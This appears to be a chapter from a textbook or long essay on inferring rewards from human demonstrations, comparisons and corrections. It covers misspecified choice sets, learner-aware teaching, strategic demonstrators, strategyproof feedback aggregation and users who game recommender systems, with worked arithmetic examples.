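To interpret an expert's choice, the learner needs to know what the alternatives were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

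The noisily rational model divides by a sum over everything the demonstrator could have done, so a wrong list of options changes what the learner infers. Suppose furniture blocks the tea robot's owner's usual detour. She can take a route with three rug squares or one of the same length with five, and she takes the one with three. The robot initially considers it equally likely that a rug square costs her 1 and that it earns her 1, and sets λ to 1 (arithmetic):

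| Rug squares on the routes the robot thinks she could take | Probability that she dislikes the rug |
|---|---|
| 3 or 5 (correct) | 88% |
| 0, 3 or 5 | 28% |
| 0 or 3 | 5% |

In the last row, the robot thinks she picked the worst available route for someone who dislikes rugs, so it becomes almost certain of the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage with simulated demonstrators in grids containing lava. They compared a robot that had the wrong list of options with one that had the right list, in 24 cases of each kind:

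| Best option | Robot's list compared with the demonstrator's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Too short | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Too long | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Too long | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The first two errors are harmless only on average. If the demonstrator would pick the same option from either list, swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the errors cancel out when both are equally likely. The severe case is in the last row, where the demonstrator can't take the best option and the robot doesn't know about some of the worse ones she rejected. The median regret in that case was still zero, but the largest was 24.7.

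Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the severe case less likely. In the rug example, adding the route with five squares improves the robot's estimate from 5% to 28%. The robot is still wrong, so it would be better to find out which routes she could actually take. They also suggest that the robot check its list with the person and fall back on some safe behaviour if she does something it had thought impossible. Most of their lists were random, so the experiment doesn't show how often people's real blind spots cause the severe case.

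### Lessons the learner cannot carry out

The learner may be unable to copy the expert's best behaviour, or may have constraints of its own. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid where a star is worth 1 and a plus is worth 0.9, and each reappears as soon as someone collects it. The best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But one learner has to avoid certain green cells, which are close to the stars.

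An expert who ignores this restriction demonstrates many stars and no pluses. The learner tries to match these counts. It can't reach the stars, and collecting a plus would take it further from the demonstration, so it ends up with almost nothing. A *learner-aware* teacher looks for the best policy that the learner can carry out and demonstrates that one. Other learners also had to avoid yellow cells, which were close to the pluses. Average rewards over ten random grids were:

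| Learner's restrictions | Expert ignores them | Expert allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Must not be on or next to a green cell | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Also not two cells from a green cell, or on a yellow cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Also not next to a yellow cell | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Also not two cells from a yellow cell | 0.00 | 1.30 |

In the second row, the learner gets 90% of the unrestricted reward, which matches the value of a plus relative to a star. So nearly all of the loss under the first teacher came from the choice of demonstration, not from the restriction itself.

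A teacher who doesn't know the learner's restrictions generally can't do better than ignore them until she sees what the learner does. Tschiatschek and colleagues give two methods for adjusting the demonstrations after each attempt. Both performed nearly as well as a fully informed teacher and clearly better than a cautious teacher who assumed that every possible restriction applied. In practice, a person teaching a robot can watch it try and then demonstrate something it is able to do.

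A skilled expert can also fail to show the learner how to recover from mistakes. The tea robot's owner never spills, so the robot never sees what to do after a spill. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. If it can recover at once, its expected time in trouble works out to about one step. If it has never seen a recovery and can't find its way back, the average is about 37 steps. In cluttered spaces, even a small error may take the learner somewhere unfamiliar. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) points out that one different push changes everything the robot touches and sees afterwards. Mammadov and colleagues found that the problem is worse when the teacher and student have different information, because a student that can't reproduce the teacher's actions also ends up in situations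 the teacher never visited.

A learner that has inferred a reward may be able to plan its own recovery, but it can't tell from the owner's tidy walks whether she would rather it clean the stain or bring a fresh cup first. The usual remedy is to collect demonstrations from the situations the learner gets into, as DAgger does. The expert must then be available while the learner practises, and collecting the demonstrations can be dangerous. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the situations a half-trained car would encounter.

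## How do the demonstrator's own interests shape the data?

A demonstrator who only wants her tea gives an expert demonstration. If she cares about the robot's later trips, she has a reason to teach it when it works only for her, and a reason to mislead it when it also works for people who want something different. If she is paid a fixed sum per cup, she has a reason to hurry.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, put the first two motives into one expression. Person i chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

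β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + average of Rᵢ(robot's trajectory)

Rᵢ is her own reward function, and β is the weight she puts on the direct results of her demonstration. At β = 0 she cares only about what the robot will do. As β grows, she behaves more like an expert.

### Several people and one robot

In one game, several people each give a robot one demonstration, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person wants to maximise her own reward, so her objective differs from the robot's. A *strategic demonstrator* misrepresents her preferences to influence what the robot does.

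Suppose a robot watches three housemates each make a pot of cocoa, coffee or tea. It then makes whichever drink most of them made, or picks one of their drinks at random if there is a tie. One of the three, the robot's owner, values cocoa at 0.5, coffee at 0.4 and tea at 0.1, and the other two make coffee and tea. If she makes cocoa, all three drinks tie and the robot's pot is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she makes coffee, the robot makes coffee too, which is worth 0.4. At β = 0 she should therefore make coffee, and the robot will wrongly conclude that coffee is her favourite. If her housemates had made cocoa and tea instead, she should have made cocoa, so her best demonstration depends on theirs.

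A rule for combining demonstrations is *straightforward* if everyone has a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that very few rules are straightforward. Some can produce only two outcomes, some let one person decide, and the rest are lotteries over such rules, such as drawing a name from a hat and doing what that person showed.

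Gibbard's theorem is usually applied to elections, but it covers any rule that turns people's choices from a finite list of actions into an outcome, whether or not chance is involved. A finite grid with a time limit has finitely many trajectories, so a demonstration can count as a vote, and no choice of IRL algorithm avoids the problem. Economists often get around the theorem by assuming preferences have a simple shape, or by letting people pay or receive money. Fickinger and colleagues argue that real tasks often have several very different good solutions, which rules out the usual simple shape, and they leave money out of their model.

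### Pulling the average

Gibbard's theorem shows that people will sometimes have a reason to mislead the robot, but not how they would do it. Fickinger and colleagues work this out for a robot that pools all the demonstrations and runs maximum-entropy IRL. This method finds weights whose predicted feature counts match the demonstrated ones, so with N demonstrations it matches their average:

predicted counts = [φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)] / N

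Now suppose that one person wants the predicted counts to equal φ\*, the counts of her own best policy. Solving for her demonstration gives

φ(τᵢ) = Nφ\* − (sum of the other people's counts)

This is the same as starting from φ\* and, for each other person, moving away from their demonstration by its distance from φ\*.

Suppose routes to the sofa cross between 0 and 5 squares of rug, and the routes with less rug are longer. The owner's ideal is 2 squares and her housemate demonstrates 4. If she demonstrates her ideal, the average of the two demonstrations is 3. If she demonstrates 0, the average is 2, which is what she wants. With two such housemates, she would need to demonstrate −2 squares to bring the average to 2. The best she can do is 0, which gives an average of 2.67.

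Her housemate can exaggerate too. If his ideal is 4, he will respond to her 0 by demonstrating 5, and the average will be 2.5. This is fairly close to the honest average of 3, but only because neither of them could exaggerate further. If the robot had to serve either one alone, it would be badly wrong about what that person wants.

When a demonstrator can't produce exactly the counts she needs, she can look for the closest ones she can produce. Fickinger and colleagues show that finding them is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time. Their solver found a strategic demonstration very quickly in a small grid, so a designer can't rely on manipulation being hard to compute.

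An earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), tested a similar solver on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 time steps. The strategic person had a reason to mislead the robot only when her interests were far from the other person's. Her weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other person cared only about the first feature, she did best by demonstrating her favourite trajectory. When the other person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to her, she did best by doing something else.

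The formula includes the other people's counts, so the strategic demonstrator has to know or guess them. If her ideal is 2 squares and she expects her housemate to demonstrate 4, she will demonstrate 0 to bring the average to 2. But if the housemate demonstrates 1, the average will be 0.5, when demonstrating her real ideal would have made it 1.5. Exaggeration is therefore risky for someone who doesn't know what the others will show. This risk may protect a robot that learns from many strangers better than the difficulty of the calculation does.

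Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned to converse from the tweets people sent it. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters trained it to make racist remarks. They sent extremely racist messages, which is the kind of exaggeration the formula describes, and sent a great many, which gave them more weight in the average. Unlike people in ordinary chat logs, they knew the system was learning from them. Tay's users disagreed with its creators as well as with each other, so the episode only partly fits a model in which the robot serves its users.

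### Making the demonstration matter

In the drinks example, the owner lied because she didn't mind what was in her own pot. If she has to drink it, making coffee instead of cocoa lowers her reward from it by 0.1. At β = 1, making cocoa gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and making coffee gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so she makes cocoa. Fickinger and colleagues call a situation *collegial* if people get enough of their reward from their own actions in this way.

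They give two thresholds for β. If all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, every rule is straightforward when β > M (Proposition 2). For other rewards, the threshold is β > M/δ, where δ is the smallest gap between any person's best and next-best rewards (Proposition 3). The reasoning is that a demonstrator who lies loses at least β × δ and gains at most M.

But M is the largest reward for *one action in one state*, and the robot may act for many steps. Suppose a task has three steps, each worth 0 or 1, so M = 1, and β = 2. The owner's best demonstration earns 3 and another earns 2. Given the housemate's demonstration, the robot would respond to the owner's best demonstration with a trip worth 0 to the owner, and to the other with a trip worth 3. Her total is 2 × 3 + 0 = 6 if she is honest and 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 if she lies, so she should lie even though β is above M.

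Over T steps, the robot's trajectory can be worth up to T × M, so the threshold in Proposition 2 should be β > T × M. The proposition is correct as stated only if T is 1 or M limits the reward of the whole trajectory. For 40 steps, the corrected threshold is 40 times higher. Proposition 3 needs the same correction, and δ has to be the gap between whole demonstrations, which can be smaller than the gap between single actions. Even with a high β, the demonstrator can still choose strategically among demonstrations that are equally good for her.

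Both thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. In the drinks example, M is at most 1 and δ is 0.1, so Proposition 3 guarantees honesty only when β is above 10. But the owner is honest whenever β is above 0.67.

A more useful question may be how many people would ever want to lie. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random, where each person's values for the options add up to 1. Only one situation gives a person a reason to lie, which is when the other two split between her second and third choices. She then compares a tie, worth ⅓, with getting her second choice. At β = 0 she should lie if her second choice is worth more than ⅓, which is true for one third of all possible sets of values. At β = 1 she should lie only if twice the value of her second choice is more than the value of her first choice plus ⅓, and the share falls to one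 ninth. The same geometry gives a general formula of 1/(3 + 6β), so the share is about 1.6% at β = 10 and never quite reaches zero. (Fickinger and colleagues' earlier paper gives 1/9 as the share that β = 1 *removes*, but the calculation gives 2/9.)

It never reaches zero because some people are almost indifferent between their first and second choices, so lying costs them almost nothing. The rug example is similar when the owner can vary her route by small amounts. Suppose her loss is the square of the distance from her ideal of 2 squares, both for her own walks and for the robot's. Her housemate still demonstrates 4 (arithmetic):

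| β | Rug squares she demonstrates, on average | Average the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.98 |

At no value of β does she become completely honest, but at β = 1 her exaggeration is already too small to matter much.

In Fickinger and colleagues' gridworld, the strategic person became honest when β was above about 100, and the total reward from the robot's behaviour then rose significantly. This number isn't comparable with the thresholds in the propositions because, to make the problem solvable, the program replaced the reward from the robot's behaviour with a squared distance between feature counts. Over 40 steps, counts can differ by tens, so the squared distance can reach the hundreds, and β has to be large to have a comparable effect.

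### Longer trials

A designer can't easily change how much somebody likes cocoa, but can change how many pots she makes before the robot takes over. The earlier paper studies this as a *bandit* problem, in which each person chooses T times from a fixed set of options, called arms, and receives the reward each time. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards, and then makes one choice for everybody.

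Suppose a strategic person picks something other than her favourite in more than a fraction f of her turns. Each such choice costs her at least Δ, the gap between her best and second-best arms. The most she can gain from the robot's single choice is R\*, the value of her best arm. She is therefore certain to lose overall if

f × T × Δ > R\*, or T > R\* / (fΔ)

Fickinger and colleagues prove that once T is above this value, a truthful strategy beats any strategy that lies this often, whatever the others do. If the robot treats each person's most frequent choice as her vote, she has to lie at least half the time to change it. In the drinks example, with R\* = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, she can't gain by lying once she has made more than 10 pots.

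This assumes that the robot will make only one pot. If it makes 1,000, the possible gain is 1,000 times larger, and she would have to make more than 10,000 pots herself before the guarantee applied. If a robot will serve a household for years, the people who live there can't realistically do most of the work first.

Honest demonstrations may also give the robot too little information. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but if each person demonstrates the option they value most, the robot will see only the first and third, which are each worth 0.6 in total. The earlier paper proves that with several people, the loss from this problem can grow in proportion to the length of the task, even when everyone is perfectly rational.

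Making people live with the results of their demonstrations gives rivals a reason to demonstrate honestly, but it also discourages cooperative people from teaching. In the office-supplies game, where the human and the robot want the same thing, a β of 100 would cut the share of people who should give an instructive demonstration from 10.9% to 3.4%. Designers should therefore collect demonstrations from real work if they expect rivalry, but let people demonstrate with little at stake, perhaps in a simulator, if they expect cooperation.

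Fickinger and colleagues try to make demonstrations both honest and informative by changing the rules. Their robot lets people choose in turn, but carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Once someone has had her favourite, she gains nothing by asking for it again, so she moves on to her second choice. The robot gives each option 1 point for being somebody's first choice, ½ for being their second, ⅓ for their third and so on. It may also stop early and pick at random, which gives people a reason to choose their favourites first. At the end, the robot is more likely to choose options with more points.

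They prove that with M options, the best possible total is at most a constant times √(M log M) times the method's average total. For 100 options, √(M log M) is about 21, so the guarantee is weak. In the two-person example, by direct calculation, the method picks the compromise only about 30% of the time, slightly less often than a purely random choice would.

### Rules that resist exaggeration

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem when people compare pairs of behaviours instead of demonstrating. Such comparisons are the usual way to collect human feedback for language models. A method is *strategyproof* if a labeler's best strategy is always to report her true preferences.

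Existing methods for combining different people's preferences are provably not strategyproof, and one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. For example, a labeler who disagrees strongly with everyone else can claim to care a great deal about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. The method gives weight to this claim, which lets her steer the outcome on the features that do matter to her.

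With k labelers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, however much data it has. The proof turns the problem into an election and applies a version of Gibbard's theorem. For example, suppose ten people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and they all value one compromise at 0.99. The compromise gives a total value of 9.9. Drawing a name from a hat and giving that person their favourite is strategyproof, but it gives a total of only 1.

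Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this worst case by assuming that the policy can vary each feature independently. Their method estimates each labeler's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It also evaluates each policy under the least favourable weights that still fit the data. A median is much harder to move than an average. If three people want the robot to cross 2, 4 and 5 squares of rug, the median is 4. If the first person claims to want 0, the median is still 4, but the average falls from 3.67 to 3.

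The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the robot estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This maximum gain also depends on how well her comparisons cover the range of possible policies. The upper bound on the group's loss has one term that falls as the number of people, k, increases and another that grows in proportion to k/√n. With four times as many people, each would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

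The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If two people have a weight of −0.1 on a feature and a third has a weight of 1, the total is 0.8, so the group benefits from that feature. But the median is −0.1, so the robot avoids it. The method approaches the best policy only under further assumptions and with many labelers, so a household of three is too small to rely on that result.

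### People who train their recommendations

The best evidence that ordinary people act strategically towards a learning system comes from recommender systems, which infer people's preferences from what they watch, skip and like. Each choice has its own consequences and also serves as a demonstration.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States. Nearly 60% said they took steps to influence their future feed. Some watched videos to the end because the videos were in the "right" category, even when they didn't enjoy them. Others skipped videos they would have liked.

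Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The songs were random for everyone, so only people's beliefs differed.

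Participants who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Participants who expected recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds (p < 0.01 for both). They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to show the algorithm more of their tastes.

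One result fits this explanation less well. If people were adjusting their signals to get better recommendations, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly to the description of the algorithm. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. Participants may have been following habits from other music services, or may have done what the description seemed to ask for. The second possibility doesn't account for the effect of expecting recommendations, because the instruction to expect them didn't mention any particular behaviour.

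In a study by Cen and colleagues, about 47% of participants said that they also adjusted their behavior outside the experiment to influence their future recommendations. One disliked a punk band's song but "liked" it anyway to get more punk. The percentage is only a rough estimate because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its counts varied a lot between runs.

Some people also try to influence what others see, as a strategic demonstrator does in Fickinger and colleagues' game. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 of 100 users said they had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

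*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, predicts that strategic behaviour by users will be relatively limited, because people rarely consider how the whole system will respond. The surveys show that many people at least try to act strategically, but every survey used a small group recruited online, whose members may know more about algorithms than most people. None of these results shows how much strategic behaviour distorts what a real platform learns.

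### Strategic behaviour without a conflict

Haupt and colleagues show that users may have a reason to distort their behaviour even if the platform wants exactly what they want. Their example has three kinds of video: majority, minority and mainstream. Majority users like all majority videos and nearly all mainstream ones. Minority users like nearly all minority videos and just as many mainstream ones. The platform first shows everyone a mixture, then decides which kind to recommend from then on.

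A minority user who watches mainstream videos looks like a majority user. Suppose minority users like 90% of the mainstream and minority videos, and the future matters twice as much as the present, as in the paper's example. A minority user who skips the mainstream videos gives up enjoyment worth 0.30, but avoids a 19% chance that the platform will mistake her for a majority user, which would mean a loss of 1.8. Avoiding that risk is worth 0.35, so she skips videos she would have enjoyed (arithmetic). Everyone in her group does the same, and the platform learns that minority users never watch mainstream videos.

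In the paper's solution, minority users also watch minority videos that they dislike. This doesn't follow from the platform's rule as the paper states it, because anyone who watches no majority or mainstream videos already gets minority ones. But people in the survey did report watching things they disliked to get more of the same kind.

The minority user in this example is a cooperative teacher with a literal learner. She successfully gives up a little reward now so that the platform will serve her better later. The harm occurs because the platform takes her behaviour at face value and uses it to estimate what her whole group enjoys. Haupt and colleagues prove that a platform which correctly anticipates this behaviour does at least as well for its users, but this requires knowing how many users of each type there are. They also suggest simpler remedies, such as giving extra weight to minority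 tastes, choosing more informative videos for the first phase, or promising to ignore some of what people watch.

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a more general model. When the user's and the platform's interests are close enough, strategic behaviour can help the platform in the short term because it contains information that ordinary behaviour doesn't. But the data can become misleading when the platform changes its algorithm. Suppose a user enjoys cat videos but skips them because watching one would fill her feed with cats. If the platform later fixes this fault, its old data will still indicate that she dislikes cats. Collecting a new signal, such as how quickly she scrolls, works only until she finds out about it.

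Their solution is an algorithm that gives users no reason to act strategically and guarantees them a minimum payoff. In practice, a platform could let people choose between several algorithms or tell it directly what they want. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* also predicts that more explicit communication would reduce people's incentives to manipulate the system.

### Hiding a preference

Some people alter their behaviour to stop the system from learning something about them, rather than to make it serve them better. One person in Haupt and colleagues' survey kept a keen interest in religion off TikTok, and another had never revealed an interest in hiking to the app. Around 30% said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode. About a third of these would watch embarrassing or risky videos, another third would watch things they didn't want to fill their feed, and the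 rest would explore more. In Cen and colleagues' survey, people described using private browsing and keeping several accounts, and one tried to be "purposefully unpredictable".

A learner that doesn't expect people to hide their preferences will interpret a missing action as a missing preference. Suppose 20% of a video platform's users like hiking videos, and the platform assumes that each of them has a 95% chance of watching at least one in a given month and that nobody else watches any. If a user watches none that month, the platform puts the probability that she likes them at 1.2%. If half of the users who like hiking videos hide it by never watching them on the platform, and the assumptions hold for everyone else, the correct probability is 11.6%. Collecting more months of data from the same users would make the platform more confident without making it more accurate.

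Concealment also weakens one of Fickinger and colleagues' arguments. They claim that the chatbot Tay would not have learned to make racist remarks if it had read people's work accounts, because offensive messages have consequences there. This is probably true, but those consequences differ from the ones in their model. When the owner has to drink her own coffee, misrepresenting her taste loses her some of the reward that the robot is trying to learn about, so she has a reason to show her real taste. An employee who posts where her employer can see risks a punishment unrelated to her taste, so she has a reason to be polite whatever she thinks. Tay would have behaved better, but it would have learned what people consider safe to say at work rather than what they would like to talk about.

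### Demonstrators who work for pay

A paid demonstrator often has no interest in the task or the robot. Both terms in Fickinger and colleagues' expression are then close to zero, and she chooses the demonstration that earns her the most for her effort. She is also showing someone else's preferences as she understands them, so even a careful demonstration may reveal nothing about her own.

Suppose a company pays $2 per demonstration. A careful one takes 15 minutes and a careless one takes 5, so careful work earns $8 an hour and careless work earns $24. If the company refuses to pay for the careless demonstrations it catches, it has to catch more than two thirds of them before careful work pays better. That may be easy if the task is to deliver a cup without spilling it. It is harder if the demonstration is supposed to show how much the client minds footprints on the rug, because the checker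 may not know that either. A worker who knows what the checker looks for will put her effort into those parts of the task.

An hourly wage removes the demonstrator's reason to rush but gives her no reason to take care. Paying her according to how well the learner performs, as Ho and colleagues promised to do for their human teachers, gives her the interests of a cooperative teacher. But the company can measure the learner's performance only if it already knows the reward, at least in the test cases. Researchers have also proposed payment rules for human feedback that make telling the truth each person's best strategy. These rules often charge each person for the effect of her report on the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

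With written tasks, a worker can also submit a language model's answer as her own. If this takes one minute and passes the check 90% of the time, it works out to $108 an hour at the same rate. A stricter quality check may make this more attractive if the model's answers pass more often than her own. The company would think it was learning from an expert, but it would be learning from another model and the worker's guesses about which answers would pass.

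## When do comparisons, corrections or instructions teach more than demonstrations?

The owner of the tea robot can teach it without demonstrating how to carry tea. She could choose between two routes it proposes, push it off the rug while it is moving, tell it to avoid the rug, or write down a reward function. Each of these is evidence of what she wants, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a single formula for interpreting all four.

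### One formula for every signal

Jeon and colleagues treat every signal as a choice that is roughly the best one available under the person's reward. To interpret it, the robot needs the set C of options she chose from and a *grounding function* ψ, which turns each option into robot behaviour. A push or a sentence has no reward of its own, but the route it leads to does. If her reward function is r, she chooses option c with probability

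P(c | r) = exp(λ × average reward of ψ(c)) / [sum of exp(λ × average reward of ψ(c′)) over every c′ in C]

This is the noisily rational model with a wider range of choices:

| Signal | Options she chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route she could have taken | The route she took |
| Comparison | The two routes the robot showed her | The route she picked |
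| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned route, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Instruction | Everything she could have told it | Any route that obeys the instruction, all equally likely |
| Stated reward | Every reward function she could have written | What the robot does in the training environment under that reward |

If the only routes are the direct one and the detour, a demonstration teaches the robot the same thing as a comparison, and either one raises its probability that its owner is careful from 50% to 86%. With more routes, the two can teach different things, as in an example from Jeon and colleagues with a rug and a goal. If both routes in a comparison end at the goal, the robot learns from the owner's answer what she thinks of the rug but nothing about the goal. A correction has the same limit, because it bends the route without moving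 the endpoints. A demonstration also shows that she wants to reach the goal, since she could have gone somewhere else.

A robot can learn less from a stated reward than the exact numbers suggest. Suppose the owner writes down a penalty of 1 for each step and an extra 5 for each rug square, and checks that the robot takes the detour in her house. If the robot took these numbers literally, it would make the wrong choice in the new house with the 12-step detour. Under the formula, the robot infers from the 5 only that it should take the detour in her house, as it would from a penalty of 1, so it stays unsure how large the penalty is. If half of the reward functions she could have written lead to the detour, her statement raises the probability of "careful" to 86%, as one demonstration does (arithmetic).

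The formula compares what the owner said with everything else she could have said, so it also keeps the robot from obeying an instruction in a useless way. A robot could avoid the rug by never leaving the kitchen, but it can infer that an owner who wanted that would have told it to stay there.

This framework also covers signals that people don't intend as teaching. A person who switches the robot off reveals that she prefers stopping at that point to whatever it was about to do. An untrodden carpet suggests that the people in the house walk around it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions, in the same terms.

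A robot learning from a demonstration has to guess what else the demonstrator could have done, and a wrong guess can cause the errors that Freedman and colleagues measured. Comparisons avoid this guess because the robot supplies both options.

### Asking about the robot's own decision

In the office-supplies game, a person who very slightly preferred staples had to make one paperclip and one staple so that the robot would do the same. The robot could instead have asked her to choose between 90 staples and 50 of each. These are worth 90(1 − θ) and 50 to her, so she would pick the staples if θ is below 4/9. If she picked the mixture, the robot could then offer her 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and she would pick the paperclips if θ is above 5/9. Her choices would identify the best batch for her without determining the exact value of θ.

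| What the robot learns from | People who get the wrong batch | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 11.1% | 69.00 |
| Instructive demonstration | 0.2% | 69.27 |
| Up to two comparisons, while she works as an expert | 0% | 69.28 |

The figures in all three rows come from arithmetic. An expert demonstration shows whether her θ is above or below ½, because her best choice changes there, but the robot's best choice changes at 4/9 and 5/9. An instructive demonstration moves her thresholds very close to the robot's, though a few people's θ still lies between the two sets of thresholds. A comparison between the robot's own batches tests her θ exactly at the robot's thresholds.

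Comparisons teach only slightly more than an instructive demonstration, but they are much easier for the person. She only has to know which option she prefers, whereas teaching by demonstration requires her to predict how the robot will interpret what she does.

She may also answer more reliably. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she is noisily rational with λ = 1, she would pick each of her three options about a third of the time. The difference between 90 staples and 50 of each is 4.1, so she would answer correctly 98% of the time. This assumes, as the exponential rule does, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

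One comparison between coffee and water would also reveal the second choice of the person who always picks tea. Comparisons can reveal preferences that differ from a person's habits, too. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a car that learned their preferences by watching them drive would be less timid than they want.

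However, the robot has to know which decision it will face. If it later gets a machine that makes 60 of each instead of 50, the lower threshold moves from 4/9 to ⅓. If the person chose the 90 staples before, that answer no longer shows whether they would still prefer them, so the robot has to ask again.

Answering questions also takes her time. The robot needs 1.56 questions on average, and they raise the total by 0.28 compared with an expert demonstration alone. On a scale where making one of each is worth 1, the questions are worth asking only if the time each one takes is worth less than about 0.18 to her (0.28 / 1.56). If the robot repeats its batch ten times, the limit rises to 1.8.

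### Starting from nothing

The robot in the office could ask good questions because it already knew that only one number mattered. A robot that knows very little can learn far more from a demonstration than from a comparison between two options, which provides at most 1 bit of information. If the owner could want her tea in any of 64 places, one perfect demonstration provides 6 bits, and getting the same information from yes-or-no questions would take at least six of them.

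Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulation on 25-by-25 grids, where the robot had to learn the weights of three colors. In each of ten rounds, it could request a demonstration or a comparison, and it picked whichever it expected to leave the smallest set of possible rewards. Demonstrations were best early and comparisons later. Using both led to less regret in new grids than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. The simulated person never made a mistake. The selection rule also somewhat favored demonstrations, because it scored them by their average result and comparisons by their worst.

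Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that demonstrations should come before the robot's questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. This argument holds for a single question but is less convincing for a series. The robot picks each question without planning the later ones, so it could end up with a better series without the demonstration. The proof also assumes that the person doesn't adapt her demonstration to what the robot still has to learn. A teacher who watches the learner's progress, as in the work of Kamalaruban and colleagues, may do better to demonstrate again later.

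DemPref starts with demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. With simulated people, one demonstration and 10 questions taught as much as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm. Extra demonstrations did not always help. The arm is hard to control, and three demonstrations taught less than one because poor demonstrations led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong rewards.

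Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations interpreted by Bayesian IRL and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They thought the arm did the task better after the comparisons, and would rather use that method again (p < 0.05 for both). After IRL, the arm often didn't head for the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. The researchers had chosen the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons to make both methods work about equally well with a simulated person. The difference therefore probably comes from how badly real people steered the arm, and several complained about the controls.

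The participants didn't find the comparisons easier overall (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each one, which adds up to 11 minutes of waiting, and one participant found it hard to see what the questions were about.

### Questions a person can answer

Some of those questions were confusing because the robot used a standard method that looks for questions whose answers it can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this standard, no question scores higher than a choice between two identical routes, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer.

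They propose choosing the question with the greatest information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about her answer − her own average uncertainty about it

Suppose the tea robot thinks its owner is equally likely to be careful or indifferent, and λ is 1. If it asks her to choose between the direct route and the detour, its uncertainty about her answer is 0.98 bits. Her own uncertainty averages 0.68 bits, so the robot expects to gain 0.30 bits of information about which type she is. If the two routes are identical, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the expected gain is zero (arithmetic). People rated questions chosen by expected gain as significantly easier to answer in all three tasks (p < 0.005).

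The robot can also subtract a penalty for her time from each question's information gain, and stop asking when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. The designer has to set this penalty in bits.

### What an hour of somebody's time buys

An older experiment measured the person's time directly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. An expert game tester supplied demonstrations, and an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips. The agents first imitated the demonstrations, then practised using a reward learned from the comparisons.

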